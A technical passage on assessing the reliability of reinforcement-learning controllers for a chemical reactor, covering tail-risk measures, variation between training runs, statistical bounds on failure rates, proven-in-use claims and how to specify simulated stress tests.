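Here q(u) is the score at position u when all days are lined up from worst to best, so that q(0.5) is the median. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the mirror image of this formula for costs, where the highest values are the worst. B's worst 1% of days consists of the 0.2% that go wrong and another 0.8% that are ordinary, so its CVaR is

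(0.002 × −1,000 + 0.008 × 104) / 0.01 = −117

For A the figure is 100.

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 100 | 101.8 |
| Median score | 100 | 104 |
| Interquartile range | 0 | 0 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of days | 100 | 81.9 |
| CVaR, worst 1% of days | 100 | −117 |
| Bad days per year | 0 | 0.73 |

The interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the scores, is a common measure of consistency, but it is zero for both controllers. CVaR separates them, though how clearly depends on α. Over the worst 10% of days, B looks only somewhat worse than A, while over the worst 0.2% its CVaR is −1,000. The result also depends on how CVaR is defined. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) defines it as the mean of all results at or below the α-quantile. Fewer than 1% of B's days are bad, so its 1% quantile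 is 104. No day scores above 104, so at α = 1% this formula gives the ordinary mean of 101.8. This definition agrees with the mean of the worst fraction α of results when scores vary smoothly, but not when a controller fails rarely and abruptly.

B would probably look better in a short trial. A 30-day trial has a 94% chance (0.998³⁰) of containing no bad day, in which case B outperforms A every day. Calculating CVaR from the trial does not help, because the estimate is based only on days that occurred. Tetteh and Fleming estimate it from 100 episodes as the average of the worst ten. For B, 100 days contain no bad day 82% of the time, and the estimate is then 104. If they contain exactly one, the estimate is −6.4. Both are far from the true value of 81.9. To judge how much a trial without bad days shows about reliability, an engineer needs an upper confidence bound on the failure probability.

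The mean is still a valid financial measure. If −1,000 is the full cost of a bad day, including lost product and a restart, B is the better purchase. But each of B's bad days is also a demand on the trip. If each contains one dangerous failure, B's dangerous failure rate is 1/(500 × 24), or 8.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, about eight times the lowest rate HSE accepts for a control system outside the safety category. The plant has a 52% chance of at least one such day in a year. With the PFD of 0.0044 calculated earlier for the trip, B and the trip would both fail about once in 310 years, a risk the daily score does not include.

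### Consistent training and a dependable policy

The network starts from random numbers and the policy tries random actions during training, so two runs of the same program can produce different policies. Chan and colleagues, citing a 2017 analysis by Henderson and others, warn that results can change with implementation details, settings chosen before training, and even the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random draws. Papers on reinforcement learning often use "reliability" to mean that repeated training runs give similar results, but once a policy is running a reactor, the reliability that matters is how rarely that policy fails.

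Chan and colleagues measure the reliability of training separately from that of a finished policy. For training, they calculate the interquartile range of scores across many separate runs and the CVaR, which here is the average score of the worst runs. For a finished policy, they calculate the same two figures across many episodes. They also measure sudden drops in score during a single training run. They tested five algorithms on simulated control tasks and four more on 60 Atari video games, and found that the algorithms with the best median performance were not always the most reliable. *Never Worse, Mostly Better* (2019) adopts their measures but uses "reliability" to mean steady progress within one training run and does not consider agreement between runs.

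A buyer installing a frozen policy needs to know that policy's failure probability. Suppose a supplier trains 20 policies, of which 19 fail on one day in 10,000 and one fails on one day in 10. The average is about one failure in 200 days, but none of the policies fails at that rate. A 30-day trial of the bad policy has a 96% chance of showing at least one failure, and the other 19 are much more reliable than the average suggests.

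Agreement between training runs helps show how likely a new policy is to be as good as the old one if the feed or the vessel changes and the supplier has to train again. Drops in performance within a run matter to a buyer whose controller keeps learning in service, because each drop would then happen in the plant.

Close agreement between training runs proves little about failures. If the simulator never combines warm cooling water with concentrated feed, all 20 policies may score within a point of one another and still close the valve at the same wrong moment when those conditions coincide. Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis (2026) found a similar problem in *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*. They trained policies to defend simulated computer networks, with 25 training runs for each combination of reward and network, and then ran the final policies for 1,000 episodes. One of their rewards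 deducted a point only when the attacker had taken over every machine. Scores during training fluctuated much less under this reward than under the more detailed ones because the policies had settled on poor behaviour. On average, these policies were the worst of the five kinds at protecting the network.

A reported average also depends on which training run the researchers chose to report. Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2026), in *Deep reinforcement learning in applied control*, trained each of their learned controllers five times and reported the run with the highest mean return in evaluation. They did this to show what each algorithm could achieve, which is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but a plant that pays for one training run may get a worse controller. A supplier that selects policies by highest mean return will also choose B over A.

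### Tests in which performance and reliability diverge

A and B are invented, but Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, found a milder form of the same divergence. They trained a controller to land a simulated aircraft-like vehicle, saved a copy after every million steps, and then tested each copy on fresh landings with random disturbances. A landing was safe only if position, vertical speed, horizontal speed, pitch and the contact of both landing legs were all within limits. The reward generally rose throughout training. The share of safe landings went up and down:

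| Training steps (millions) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe landings (%) | 41.3 | 89.8 | 82.1 | 78.9 | 79.4 | 88.6 | 94.1 | 87.2 | 88.9 | 95.7 |

A supplier who kept training to eight million steps because the reward was still improving would have delivered a less safe controller than the one from a million steps earlier. Some of the change in safety may be chance, since Jiang and Yang tested each copy on at most 100 landings. Assuming 100 landings each, the fall from 94.1% to 87.2% is 1.7 times its standard error, and the fall from 89.8% to 78.9% is about twice its standard error. The simulation was also deliberately simple. But their explanation does not depend on these details. The reward adds up how well the whole flight goes, while safety depends on meeting every limit at touchdown, so a policy can gain reward by flying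 more smoothly without its touchdowns becoming safer.

The best controller tested, which used a different algorithm, landed safely 99% of the time. If an episode on the stirred tank lasts one day, a 99% success rate would mean about one failure every 100 days.

High return also reveals little about how a controller behaves when the equipment changes. In *ControlHarbor* (2026), AI coding agents wrote controllers for simulated robots and tried to match a learned policy. On a walking humanoid, three of nine attempts covered the required distance and reached at least 90% of the policy's mean return, but all three failed when the researchers weakened the motors. When the task required robustness from the start, two of nine attempts passed every test, while a policy trained with random changes in physics and random pushes did not. However, a second learned policy, whose training also included noise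 and delay, withstood a 100-newton push that defeated the controllers from all nine attempts. Whether the coded or learned controllers were more robust depended on the conditions their designers had prepared them for.

Agyei and colleagues report a similarly mixed result closer to process control. They compared four learned controllers with a linear quadratic integral (LQI) controller, a classical design that calculates its gains from a model to minimise a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. One test used a simulated stirred-tank reactor whose output at first moves the wrong way after each control action. The learned controllers brought it to a new setpoint faster, with rise times of 0.6 to 2.3 seconds, compared with 3.9 for LQI. One of them also recovered from a disturbance in about 3.5 seconds, while LQI took 6. But the fastest learned controller overshot the setpoint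 by 34.5%, and LQI did not overshoot.

LQI also had a much larger gain margin, which measures how much more strongly a process can respond to the controller before the loop becomes unstable. On the reactor, the margin was 40 for LQI and between 1.8 and 2.5 for the learned controllers. On a second system, two masses joined by a spring, the learned controllers would have become unstable if the response had strengthened by 18 to 39%, while LQI could have taken an elevenfold increase (figures converted from the paper's decibels). Increases of 18 to 39% are quite possible in a plant. After a maintenance crew cleans a fouled cooling jacket, for example, each movement of the valve has a stronger effect on the temperature. A policy with a small margin might control the tank well until the cleaning, with no warning in its mean return, and then swing the temperature towards the trip limit.

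The learned controllers did better under other conditions. On a simulated underwater vehicle, all four stayed stable while LQI became unstable when the test included rudder limits and behaviour missing from the model. On the spring system, LQI had the lowest tracking error but used two to three times the control effort. The comparison is not quite fair to LQI, because Agyei and colleagues used the same LQI weights for every system. The learned controllers' faster response on the reactor also does not show that learning found a better solution, because the reward was the negative of the cost that LQI minimises, and the reactor model was linear, the case for which LQI is optimal. The learned controllers had probably settled on a different balance between speed and effort.

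*To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) suggests that learning is likely to help when the uncertainty in a process has a pattern that a controller can learn, because the controller can then be less cautious than a design that guards against every possibility. For example, a controller could learn that cooling water warms every summer, but not on which day a valve will stick. Gu combined learning with PID because the learned policies found settings that simple controllers missed but were often unstable.

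### Can the reward or a constraint prevent rare failures?

Advocates of reinforcement learning can reasonably reply that the engineer in the example of A and B chose the wrong reward. A failure probability is itself an average. If the reward is −1 for an episode with a dangerous failure and 0 for any other, the mean return is minus the failure probability, and a training method that truly maximised it would produce the policy with the lowest probability of dangerous failure. In practice an engineer would combine such a penalty with the ordinary reward. In the example, the mean then favours A if a bad day under B scores below −1,896.

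The rarer the failure, the larger the penalty has to be. If B failed on one day in 10,000, the bad day would have to score below −39,896 before A had the higher average. The engineer has to choose the penalty before training, without knowing how often the trained policy will fail. The reward used by Agyei and colleagues squares the error, which gives large deviations more weight, so one minute at 90 °C is penalised as much as 100 minutes at 81 °C. That is still a small penalty for a reactor heading towards a runaway. Domański notes that controllers tuned to minimise squared error also tend to act aggressively.

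A penalty also has no effect until the failure occurs during training. The 300,000 one-minute steps mentioned earlier as a plausible length of training amount to 208 days. If the conditions that trigger B's failure occur on one day in 500, there is a 66% chance that they never occur in those 208 days, in which case the size of the penalty makes no difference. A simulator can run for far longer, and an engineer who knows the triggering conditions can make them more frequent in it. Neither helps if the simulator cannot produce those conditions.

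The results of Bates and colleagues fit this explanation. Their least successful reward penalised only the complete loss of the network. The most successful added a point for every step on which no machine was compromised, which gave the policy regular feedback on what it should be doing. It also did better than the detailed rewards, which scored many different states and actions. Bates and colleagues conclude that simple rewards work well if they match the real goal and the policy encounters them often, and a policy does not often encounter a penalty given only for a rare accident. The details of a reward can matter in control problems too. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Control for Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), which combined reinforcement learning with PID and with MPC, two reward designs made one of the MPC versions train quickly but left it noticeably less resilient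 under attack.

With constraints, the engineer does not have to decide how heavily the reward should penalise failure. The engineer instead defines a cost, such as the number of minutes above 90 °C, and training maximises the return while keeping the cost within a budget. Most methods, however, apply the budget to the average cost per episode. Tetteh and Fleming describe a policy that has no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although one episode in ten has a cost four times the budget. A common training method adjusts its penalty according to the difference between mean cost and budget, so it makes the same adjustment for this policy as for one that has a cost of 10 in every episode.

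Tetteh and Fleming then measured how large the problem is on simulated robots, again with a budget of 25. When the robots had to reach a goal among hazards, one method had a mean cost of 19, within the budget, but the worst tenth of its episodes averaged 139. It also barely did the task, with a return of 2.9. The methods with the highest returns got about 25, but they exceeded the budget even on average. Tetteh and Fleming next tried four stricter kinds of constraint, including some that act directly on the worst episodes. As they tightened these constraints, the return fell towards zero while the average cost of the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

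The same approach worked on simulated running robots with a speed limit. In the two tasks with the worst tails, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget while maintaining the return, and one did so by training to a lower budget than the real one. Tetteh and Fleming tentatively suggest that this depends on whether a policy can often produce episodes that are both safe and successful. A constraint would then be promising for the stirred tank if the best operating point is 80 °C and the danger starts at 90 °C, but much less promising for a process that earns the most very close to its limit.

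Training can also target the tail directly by maximising CVaR instead of the mean. However, *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work showing that a fixed risk level can keep a learner from learning from rare successes. If only the worst episodes count, a policy that happens to find a better way of running the process gets no credit for it. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026), which deals with financial losses, also observes that only a small fraction of training experience provides information about the extreme tail. It addresses this shortage with extreme value theory, which fits a curve to the losses above a high threshold and uses it to estimate larger ones. This could work for a reactor whose worst excursions are bigger versions of its ordinary ones, but not for controller B, which scores exactly 104 until it scores −1,000 and so provides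 no moderate losses to fit a curve to.

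## How much testing a reliability claim needs

Controller B overheats the tank on one day in 500, so a 30-day trial will most likely contain no bad day. The plant can still use the trial to set an upper bound on how often bad days occur. If the chance of a bad day were p, the probability of thirty good days in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 9.5%. The trial therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that B has at most about 35 bad days a year. To lower this upper bound to B's true rate of 0.2%, the plant would need 1,497 good days in a row, or just over four years.

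### Hours without a failure

For a controller that runs continuously, the same reasoning gives a bound on a constant failure rate λ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which the chance of running T hours without a failure is 5%:

exp(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05)/T = 3.0/T

Showing that a controller meets HSE's figure of 10⁻⁵ per hour therefore takes about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same figure, and 460,000 hours for 99% confidence. The higher confidence adds about half to the testing time, while showing a failure rate ten times lower takes ten times as long.

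The 95% confidence level means that a controller with a true failure rate above 10⁻⁵ per hour would complete 300,000 hours without a failure less than one time in 20. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that this particular controller's rate is 10⁻⁵ or lower, which also depends on what the engineers knew about the controller before the test.

Such a test also rejects many controllers that meet the claim. A controller with a failure rate of exactly 10⁻⁵ has a 5% chance of passing. The chance rises to 22% at half that rate and 74% at a tenth of it. To be fairly sure of passing, a supplier needs a controller more than ten times better than the claim, or a test plan that allows some failures.

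When failures occur, the upper bound is the failure rate that would give a 5% chance of seeing that many or fewer. It is 4.7/T after one failure and 7.8/T after three. The policy with three dangerous failures in 6,000 hours had an observed rate of 5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour and an upper bound of 1.3 × 10⁻³ per hour.

### Independent episodes

Simulated tests usually consist of separate episodes, each of which either contains a failure or does not. If k of n independent episodes fail, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound at confidence 1 − δ is the failure probability p that solves

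P(k or fewer failures in n episodes, given p) = δ

With no failures, this becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = δ, the formula used for the 30-day trial, and at 95% confidence p is close to 3/n. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses this bound to decide whether to accept a policy. It avoids the more familiar method based on the normal distribution because that method is unreliable near zero. After ten episodes without a failure, it would give an upper bound of exactly zero.

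The table shows how quickly failures lengthen a test. The episode counts come from GS and colleagues.

| Failures seen | Hours to show 10⁻⁵ per hour, 95% confidence | Episodes to show 5% per episode, 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 45 |
| 1 | 474,000 | 77 |
| 3 | 775,000 | 132 |
| 10 | 1,700,000 | 306 |

A policy that has failed 100 times needs 2,275 episodes in total to pass, because its failure rate is then hard to distinguish from the limit. GS and colleagues suggest saving effort by adding episodes only while a pass still looks possible. But a tester who recalculates the bound after every episode and stops as soon as the policy passes has more than a 10% chance of accepting a policy that should fail. The stated confidence holds only if the tester fixes the number of episodes in advance or uses a method designed for repeated checks.

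### From episodes to hours

Machine-learning papers usually give failures per episode and process engineers give failures per hour, and few publications convert one into the other. If an episode lasts h hours and failures are equally likely throughout it, the conversion is

λ = −ln(1 − p)/h

A 5% failure probability per eight-hour episode corresponds to 0.0064 failures per hour, or 56 a year, which is about 640 times the target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. That target is equivalent to 8 × 10⁻⁵ per episode, and showing it at 95% confidence takes about 37,500 episodes without a failure. Showing 5% per episode at the same confidence takes 59 failure-free episodes.

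The same conversion works for single decisions. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli apply it to a flight computer that handles ten inputs a second. To keep its probability of failure in a ten-hour flight below 10⁻⁹, the computer must fail on fewer than three in every 10¹⁵ inputs. The policy on the stirred tank decides only once a minute, so a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour corresponds to one failed decision in six million. Successive decisions in the tank are not independent, however, so engineers should use whole episodes as the trials.

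The conversion is valid only if both figures count the same kind of failure. A paper on reinforcement learning may count an episode that ends with the tank at 77 °C as a failure, but in the plant that is at most a performance failure, and the 10⁻⁵ figure counts dangerous failures. The conversion also depends on when failures occur within an episode. If a policy fails only in the first half hour after a restart, its yearly number of failures depends on how often the plant restarts. Eight-hour episodes that each begin with a restart would greatly overstate the failures of a tank that runs for months without restarting.

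### An acceptance test for sealed policies

GS and colleagues designed CORE-RL for buyers who receive a policy as a sealed program or a remote service. Their example is a telecom operator that has to check control software it buys from several vendors. The buyer can send the policy a state and read the action it returns, but cannot inspect its network, reward or training.

In CORE-RL, an episode is a failure if the policy does not complete its task or if its safety cost over the episode exceeds a budget. Both conditions are needed because a policy could avoid every safety violation by ending each episode immediately, or could always complete its task while breaking the safety limits.

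The tests used three simulated robots. An "ant" had to stay within a speed limit, while a car and a simpler point-shaped robot had to reach a goal. GS and colleagues trained one policy for each robot with each of four algorithms. PPO and TRPO only maximise return, and the other two are versions of them designed to also keep the average safety cost under a limit. They then froze the policies and ran each for 10,000 episodes in every test setting. The settings differed in the amount of sensor and actuator noise. A policy passed in a setting if its upper bound was no higher than 5%.

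They wanted 90% confidence in all of a policy's results together. With nine settings there are nine opportunities to pass a policy wrongly, so they divided the permitted 10% error by nine and calculated each bound at 98.9% confidence. This is called a Bonferroni correction. Some results without added noise were:

| Policy | Task failures | Safety failures | Either | Upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
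| Car, TRPO | 0% | 19.7% | 19.7% | 20.6% | Fail |
| Point, PPO | 0% | 10.6% | 10.6% | 11.3% | Fail |
| Car, PPO with safety limit | 10.1% | 3.7% | 13.7% | 14.5% | Fail |
| Car, TRPO with safety limit | 1.6% | 3.0% | 4.6% | 5.1% | Fail |
| Point, TRPO with safety limit | 0.8% | 2.1% | 2.9% | 3.3% | Pass |
| Ant, TRPO with safety limit | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 1.0% | Pass |

Only two of the twelve policies passed. On the car and point robots, the four policies trained without a safety limit completed the task in all 40,000 episodes but broke the safety budget in 11 to 20% of them. All four would have passed a test that checked only whether the robot reached its goal. The car policy trained by TRPO with a safety limit would have passed a test of either task failures or safety failures alone, but it failed when the test counted both.

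The policy was rejected narrowly. It failed in 460 of 10,000 episodes (4.6%), which gave a bound of 5.1% against the threshold of 5%. Without the correction for nine settings, the 90% bound would have been 4.9% and the policy would have passed. It passed at two settings with normally distributed actuator noise, where it failed in 4.4% of episodes, but was rejected when the noise had a uniform distribution of the same size. The noise probably didn't improve the driving, because chance can easily produce differences this small. The policy's true failure probability is probably about 4.5%, which is too close to 5% for 10,000 episodes to show reliably whether the policy meets the threshold. A buyer should treat results like these as undecided, not as evidence that the car needs actuator noise to be safe.

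Sensor noise had a much larger effect. With noise scaled to 5% of each measurement's range, the same car policy failed in 74% of episodes. For a thermometer that reads from 0 to 150 °C, 5% of the range is 7.5 °C, which is fifteen times the error allowed in the stirred tank's operating domain. This result is relevant to a plant only if the plant's instruments could be that inaccurate.

The choice of safety budget also mattered more than any statistical detail, so a supplier who sets the budget can largely determine the result. GS and colleagues trained the safety-limited policies to an average safety cost of 25 per episode but allowed 100 in the test. Under small hostile disturbances to its sensors and actuators, the ant policy that passed had an upper bound that averaged 3% across the nine settings with a budget of 100, 38% with a budget of 50, and 80% with a budget of 25.

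CORE-RL also calculates a lower bound on the average reward, but this bound was far less useful. The car policy had an average reward of 23, while the guaranteed minimum for its true average was −277. The bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes nothing about the rewards except their lowest and highest possible values, so the very wide range of rewards here made it loose. Failures do not have this problem because they are recorded as either 0 or 1, which keeps the range small.

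All of these tests used simulated robots, and GS and colleagues say that CORE-RL still needs a trial in a real deployment. They trained each policy from a single random seed, so the results apply only to those twelve policies, not to the algorithms in general.

Even the best result would not show that a controller meets the target for a process plant. The ant policy had no safety failures in 10,000 noise-free episodes, which gives a corrected upper bound of 0.045% on the probability of failure per episode. If each episode represented eight hours of operation, the bound would be 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, more than five times the target.

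### Can testing reach very low failure rates?

Butler and Finelli (1993), who worked at NASA, argued that no test can show failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they called ultrareliable. A flight system that meets their required failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours. Even with 10,000 copies under test at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. Butler and Finelli classified 10⁻⁵ per hour as only moderate reliability.

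Correcting each fault as it appears and extrapolating the improvement is one possible way around the problem, but it soon becomes inefficient. Littlewood and Strigini show this with test data from a command and control system. By the 40th failure, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and by the 130th it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so later faults take longer to find and correcting them improves the program less.

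Another is to run several versions of a program and let them vote. Butler and Finelli consider three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours. If they fail independently, two of them will fail together about 3 × 10⁻⁸ times per hour. But if a shared mistake makes two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a one-year test will probably not reveal it, and an engineer who assumes independence will overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of more than 300. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions of a program and a million inputs, versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Three learned policies voting on the cooling valve could easily fail together too if they all trained in one simulator.

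Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a tester can run much faster than real time. They expected few real-time systems to qualify, because slower systems usually need more computing for each input and because checking the answers also takes time. The stirred tank seems to qualify, because it needs only one decision a minute and a program can easily check whether the simulated temperature crossed a limit. If a simulator computes each minute in a tenth of a second, simulating 300,000 hours takes 500 hours of computing, which is about three weeks on one processor or a day on 21. A detailed model of a large plant would take longer, but testing to 10⁻⁵ per hour is feasible in simulation.

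The main doubt is then about the simulator. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so other doubts now matter more, such as those about the test equipment and the program that judges the results. Suppose engineers see a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out a condition in which the policy fails twice a year. No number of simulated episodes can then make them more than 90% confident in a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

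Littlewood and Strigini deny having said that nobody can demonstrate a probability of failure on demand below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵, though people often cite them for that limit. They think what a test can show depends on the system, the available evidence and the buyer's budget. Ashmore (2014) similarly argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can usefully quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. Ashmore therefore does not expect standards to require it, and warns that a company that only follows the standard may miss chances to reduce risk. IEC 61508 does recommend statistical testing, most strongly (according to Daniels and Tudor) for safety software at level 4, the strictest of its four safety integrity levels, where such testing is least likely to succeed.

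### Adding what engineers already know

The bounds above use only test results, whereas Bayesian methods also use earlier evidence. The assessor expresses that evidence as a prior, a probability distribution over possible values of the failure probability, and updates it with the test results. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that the result is a probability that the failure probability is below the required limit. A buyer wants to know this, but it depends on a prior that someone has to justify.

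Jiang and Yang used a Bayesian rule to approve or reject their landing controllers. They required a safe landing at least 95% of the time, and they began by treating every success probability from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The controller that landed safely in 95.7% of tests had only a 57% probability of having a true success rate of at least 95%. For the controller that landed safely in 99% of tests, that probability was 96%, which was high enough for approval.

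A uniform prior of this kind contributes almost nothing to a strict claim. If all episodes succeed, it reduces the number needed by exactly one, so showing 8 × 10⁻⁵ per episode still takes about 37,500. Littlewood and Strigini reach a similarly discouraging result for continuous operation. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and sees t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of another t hours without one is

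t₀/(t₀ + t)

After one year without a failure, the chance of a second such year is only 50%.

A stronger prior reduces the testing needed, but the conclusion may then depend almost entirely on the prior. Suppose engineers consider their earlier evidence about the stirred tank's policy equivalent to b hours of failure-free testing. With a simple exponential prior, the probability that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour after T more hours without a failure is 1 − exp(−10⁻⁵ × (b + T)). If they can test for 10,000 hours, about 14 months, b must be 290,000 for them to reach 95%. But that prior already makes them 94.5% sure before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini make the same point with a target of a million hours and a test of a thousand.

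Conservative Bayesian inference tries to avoid such invented precision. In the version by Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, the assessor states only those beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then considers every prior consistent with them and reports the worst prediction. For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a policy has no dangerous faults at all in its operating domain, and have no opinion about how bad it is otherwise. If the policy runs for 1,000 independent days without a failure, its chance of getting through another 365 is

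(0.9 + 0.1·s¹³⁶⁵) / (0.9 + 0.1·s¹⁰⁰⁰)

Here s is the chance of a failure-free day if the policy has a fault. A frequent fault would almost certainly have caused a failure in the first 1,000 days, and a very rare one would be unlikely to cause a failure in the next year. The worst case is a fault between these extremes, causing a failure about once in 1,130 days. Even then, the policy has a 98.8% chance of a failure-free year. If the assessor is only 50% sure that the policy has no faults, that chance falls to 91.7%. The formula for an observer with no prior knowledge gives 73%.

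The calculation is sound, but a starting belief of 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini argue that careful development is evidence that software may be free of faults, not evidence for any particular failure rate, so the right starting point is a belief that the software has no faults. But they also showed in 1993 that a supplier's record proves little. If n earlier products were all successful and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will be successful is (n + 1)/(n + 2). To justify 90%, a supplier would need eight earlier policies, all similar to the new one and all known to be free of dangerous faults. Salako and Muhammad also mention, as evidence, successful operation elsewhere and reuse of code that experts have already analysed in detail. Such analysis may exist for the software around a policy, but rarely for the network itself.

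All these calculations assume independent trials. Salako and Muhammad warn that even small departures from independence can change the result substantially. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that when earlier evidence is weak and tests may be correlated, a long run of successes can eventually reduce a conservative assessor's confidence, because the successes are also compatible with a system that is not quite reliable enough. Correlation is more of a problem when the trials are days in a running plant than when they are simulated episodes with fresh starting conditions.

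### Proven in use, and why retraining restarts the count

Many suppliers would like to count past operation instead of running new tests. Functional-safety standards call equipment with a sufficient record "proven in use", and Annex D of IEC 61508-7 gives the statistics for software. This option appeals to suppliers whose software was not developed according to IEC 61508, and Ladkin knows of such process-control software in wide use across Europe. The IEC is revising the annex to add explanations and examples (IEC, 2026). Voting on the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, but the 2010 edition is still the published one.

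Ladkin and Littlewood describe a typical claim, in which a client has logs of 100 million hours of an operating system performing a function without failure and wants to use it in a safety system. The hours are more than sufficient, but the claim fails because the client cannot show from the logs that the new application will supply the same inputs equally often. Ladkin and Littlewood require the two distributions of inputs to be identical, not merely similar. For example, some programs enter a maintenance mode when they receive a rare combination of inputs. Ordinary operating records would not include that combination, but if the new application occasionally produces it, the program will stop doing its job each time.

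An engineer may not know which conditions matter. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite navigation signals. When the assessors switched on a jammer, the program soon stopped working. Years of operation with a good signal would not have revealed this dependence.

The record must also include every failure. If a plant's log misses half of the dangerous failures, an empty log over T hours gives an upper bound of 6.0/T on the failure rate instead of 3.0/T, and supporting a claim of 10⁻⁵ per hour takes 68 years of operation with an empty log. This is why the definition for the stirred tank uses the trip's own thermometer and replays operator takeovers.

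The program must also not carry anything over from one run to the next, although Ladkin and Littlewood interpret this condition generously. A program that stores recent temperatures to calculate how fast they are rising can still meet it, because the whole sequence of readings can count as one input. A policy that sees the last ten readings could meet it in the same way, but one with a memory that never resets could not.

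Thirty-five reactors of the same design, all running the same frozen policy, could accumulate the necessary 300,000 hours in about a year. The policy would encounter different conditions at each, because one reactor will have warmer water and another a stickier valve. The combined record would therefore support a claim about that group of reactors, weighted by the hours each contributed, but not about another reactor with a different feed.

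Retraining creates a new policy, so the count of failure-free operation has to start again. Littlewood and Strigini explain that a correction to ordinary software may introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse it could be than the old one. Only another long run without a failure can restore confidence. When engineers change one part of conventional equipment, the record of the other parts remains valid. A neural network generally has no such separate parts, so none of its record carries over.

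After a policy is retrained, rerunning 37,500 simulated episodes takes only computing time, but hours of plant operation have to be accumulated again from zero. If the operators retrain the policy once a year to follow changes in the feed, no version runs for more than 8,760 hours. Even with no failures, the best upper bound that operation alone can give is then 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, 34 times the target.

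Repeated retraining can also weaken a simulated test. If engineers retrain a policy on the episodes it failed and then test it on those same episodes, a pass shows little about how it will handle new ones, so each version needs fresh episodes. Even then, each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. If a supplier tests seven policies at 90% confidence, each just bad enough to deserve rejection, there is a 52% chance that at least one passes. The buyer therefore needs to know how many versions failed before the one on offer, and should correct the confidence level for them, as GS and colleagues did for their nine settings.

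## What simulated stress tests can establish

A simulator can run the 37,500 episodes needed to support a strict claim if none of them fails, and it can repeat them after every retraining. It can also combine warm weather, unusual feed and worn equipment in ways that might not occur in a plant for years. However, the result holds only for that simulator and the conditions the engineers sampled.

### Specifying the operating domain

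The operating domain given earlier for the stirred tank is a list of ranges. A simulated test must also specify how often each condition occurs, because the failure probability it produces is an average over the episodes. If a policy fails in 10% of episodes with difficult conditions and never in the rest, the measured failure probability is 3% when 30% of the test episodes are difficult and 0.1% when 1% are.

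A fuller specification for the reactor might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Condition | Range | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Feed rate | 70–100% of design | At 100% for four days in five |
| Feed concentration | Recipe ± 5% | New value with each delivery; over 3% too strong on one day in 20 |
| Cooling water | 5–24 °C | From the site's hourly records; above 21 °C on one day in 10 |
| Thermometer | Noise of 0.1 °C, offset up to 0.5 °C | Noise always; new offset after each calibration |
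| Dead time | 3–6 minutes | 4 minutes on most days, longer at low water flow |
| Valve stiction | 0–3% of travel | Below 1% after an overhaul, rising until the next |

Dead time is the delay between a valve movement and the first change in the thermometer reading. If a policy was trained with a dead time of four minutes but the real delay is six, it may keep opening the valve for too long and overcool the tank. Stiction is friction that holds a valve still until the command has changed by some minimum amount, after which the valve jumps. With 3% stiction, if a policy raises its command by one percentage point each minute, the valve stays still for two minutes and then moves three points at once.

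The frequencies can come from plant data or from expert judgement. A plant probably has years of cooling-water temperature records, but engineers may have to test the valves to find out how much they stick. The specification also has to include which conditions occur together. In the table, warm water and strong feed would coincide on one day in 200 if they were independent, or about twice a year. If the supplier delivers its strongest feed only in hot weather, they coincide on one day in 20, or 18 times a year. A test that sampled the two independently would then understate the frequency of failures caused by the combination tenfold.

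A controller can perform very differently just outside the range it was trained on. In *PC-Gym*, Bloor, Torraca and colleagues (2024) present free software that simulates chemical processes for research on reinforcement learning. They trained two policies, with the algorithms SAC and DDPG, to hold a stirred tank at a constant temperature while the feed temperature jumped to a random value between 330 and 370 K. Over ten such jumps, the SAC policy fell short of an ideal controller by 77 points on their scale and the DDPG policy by 139. When the feed temperature jumped to 375 K, only 5 K outside the training range, the SAC policy fell short by 525 points and the DDPG policy by 408. The SAC policy had reacted more forcefully inside the range, and at 375 K it overreacted and sent the reactor temperature up sharply. This result comes from one jump and one pair of policies, but a buyer who tested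 only up to 370 K would have chosen the policy that did worse at 375 K.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

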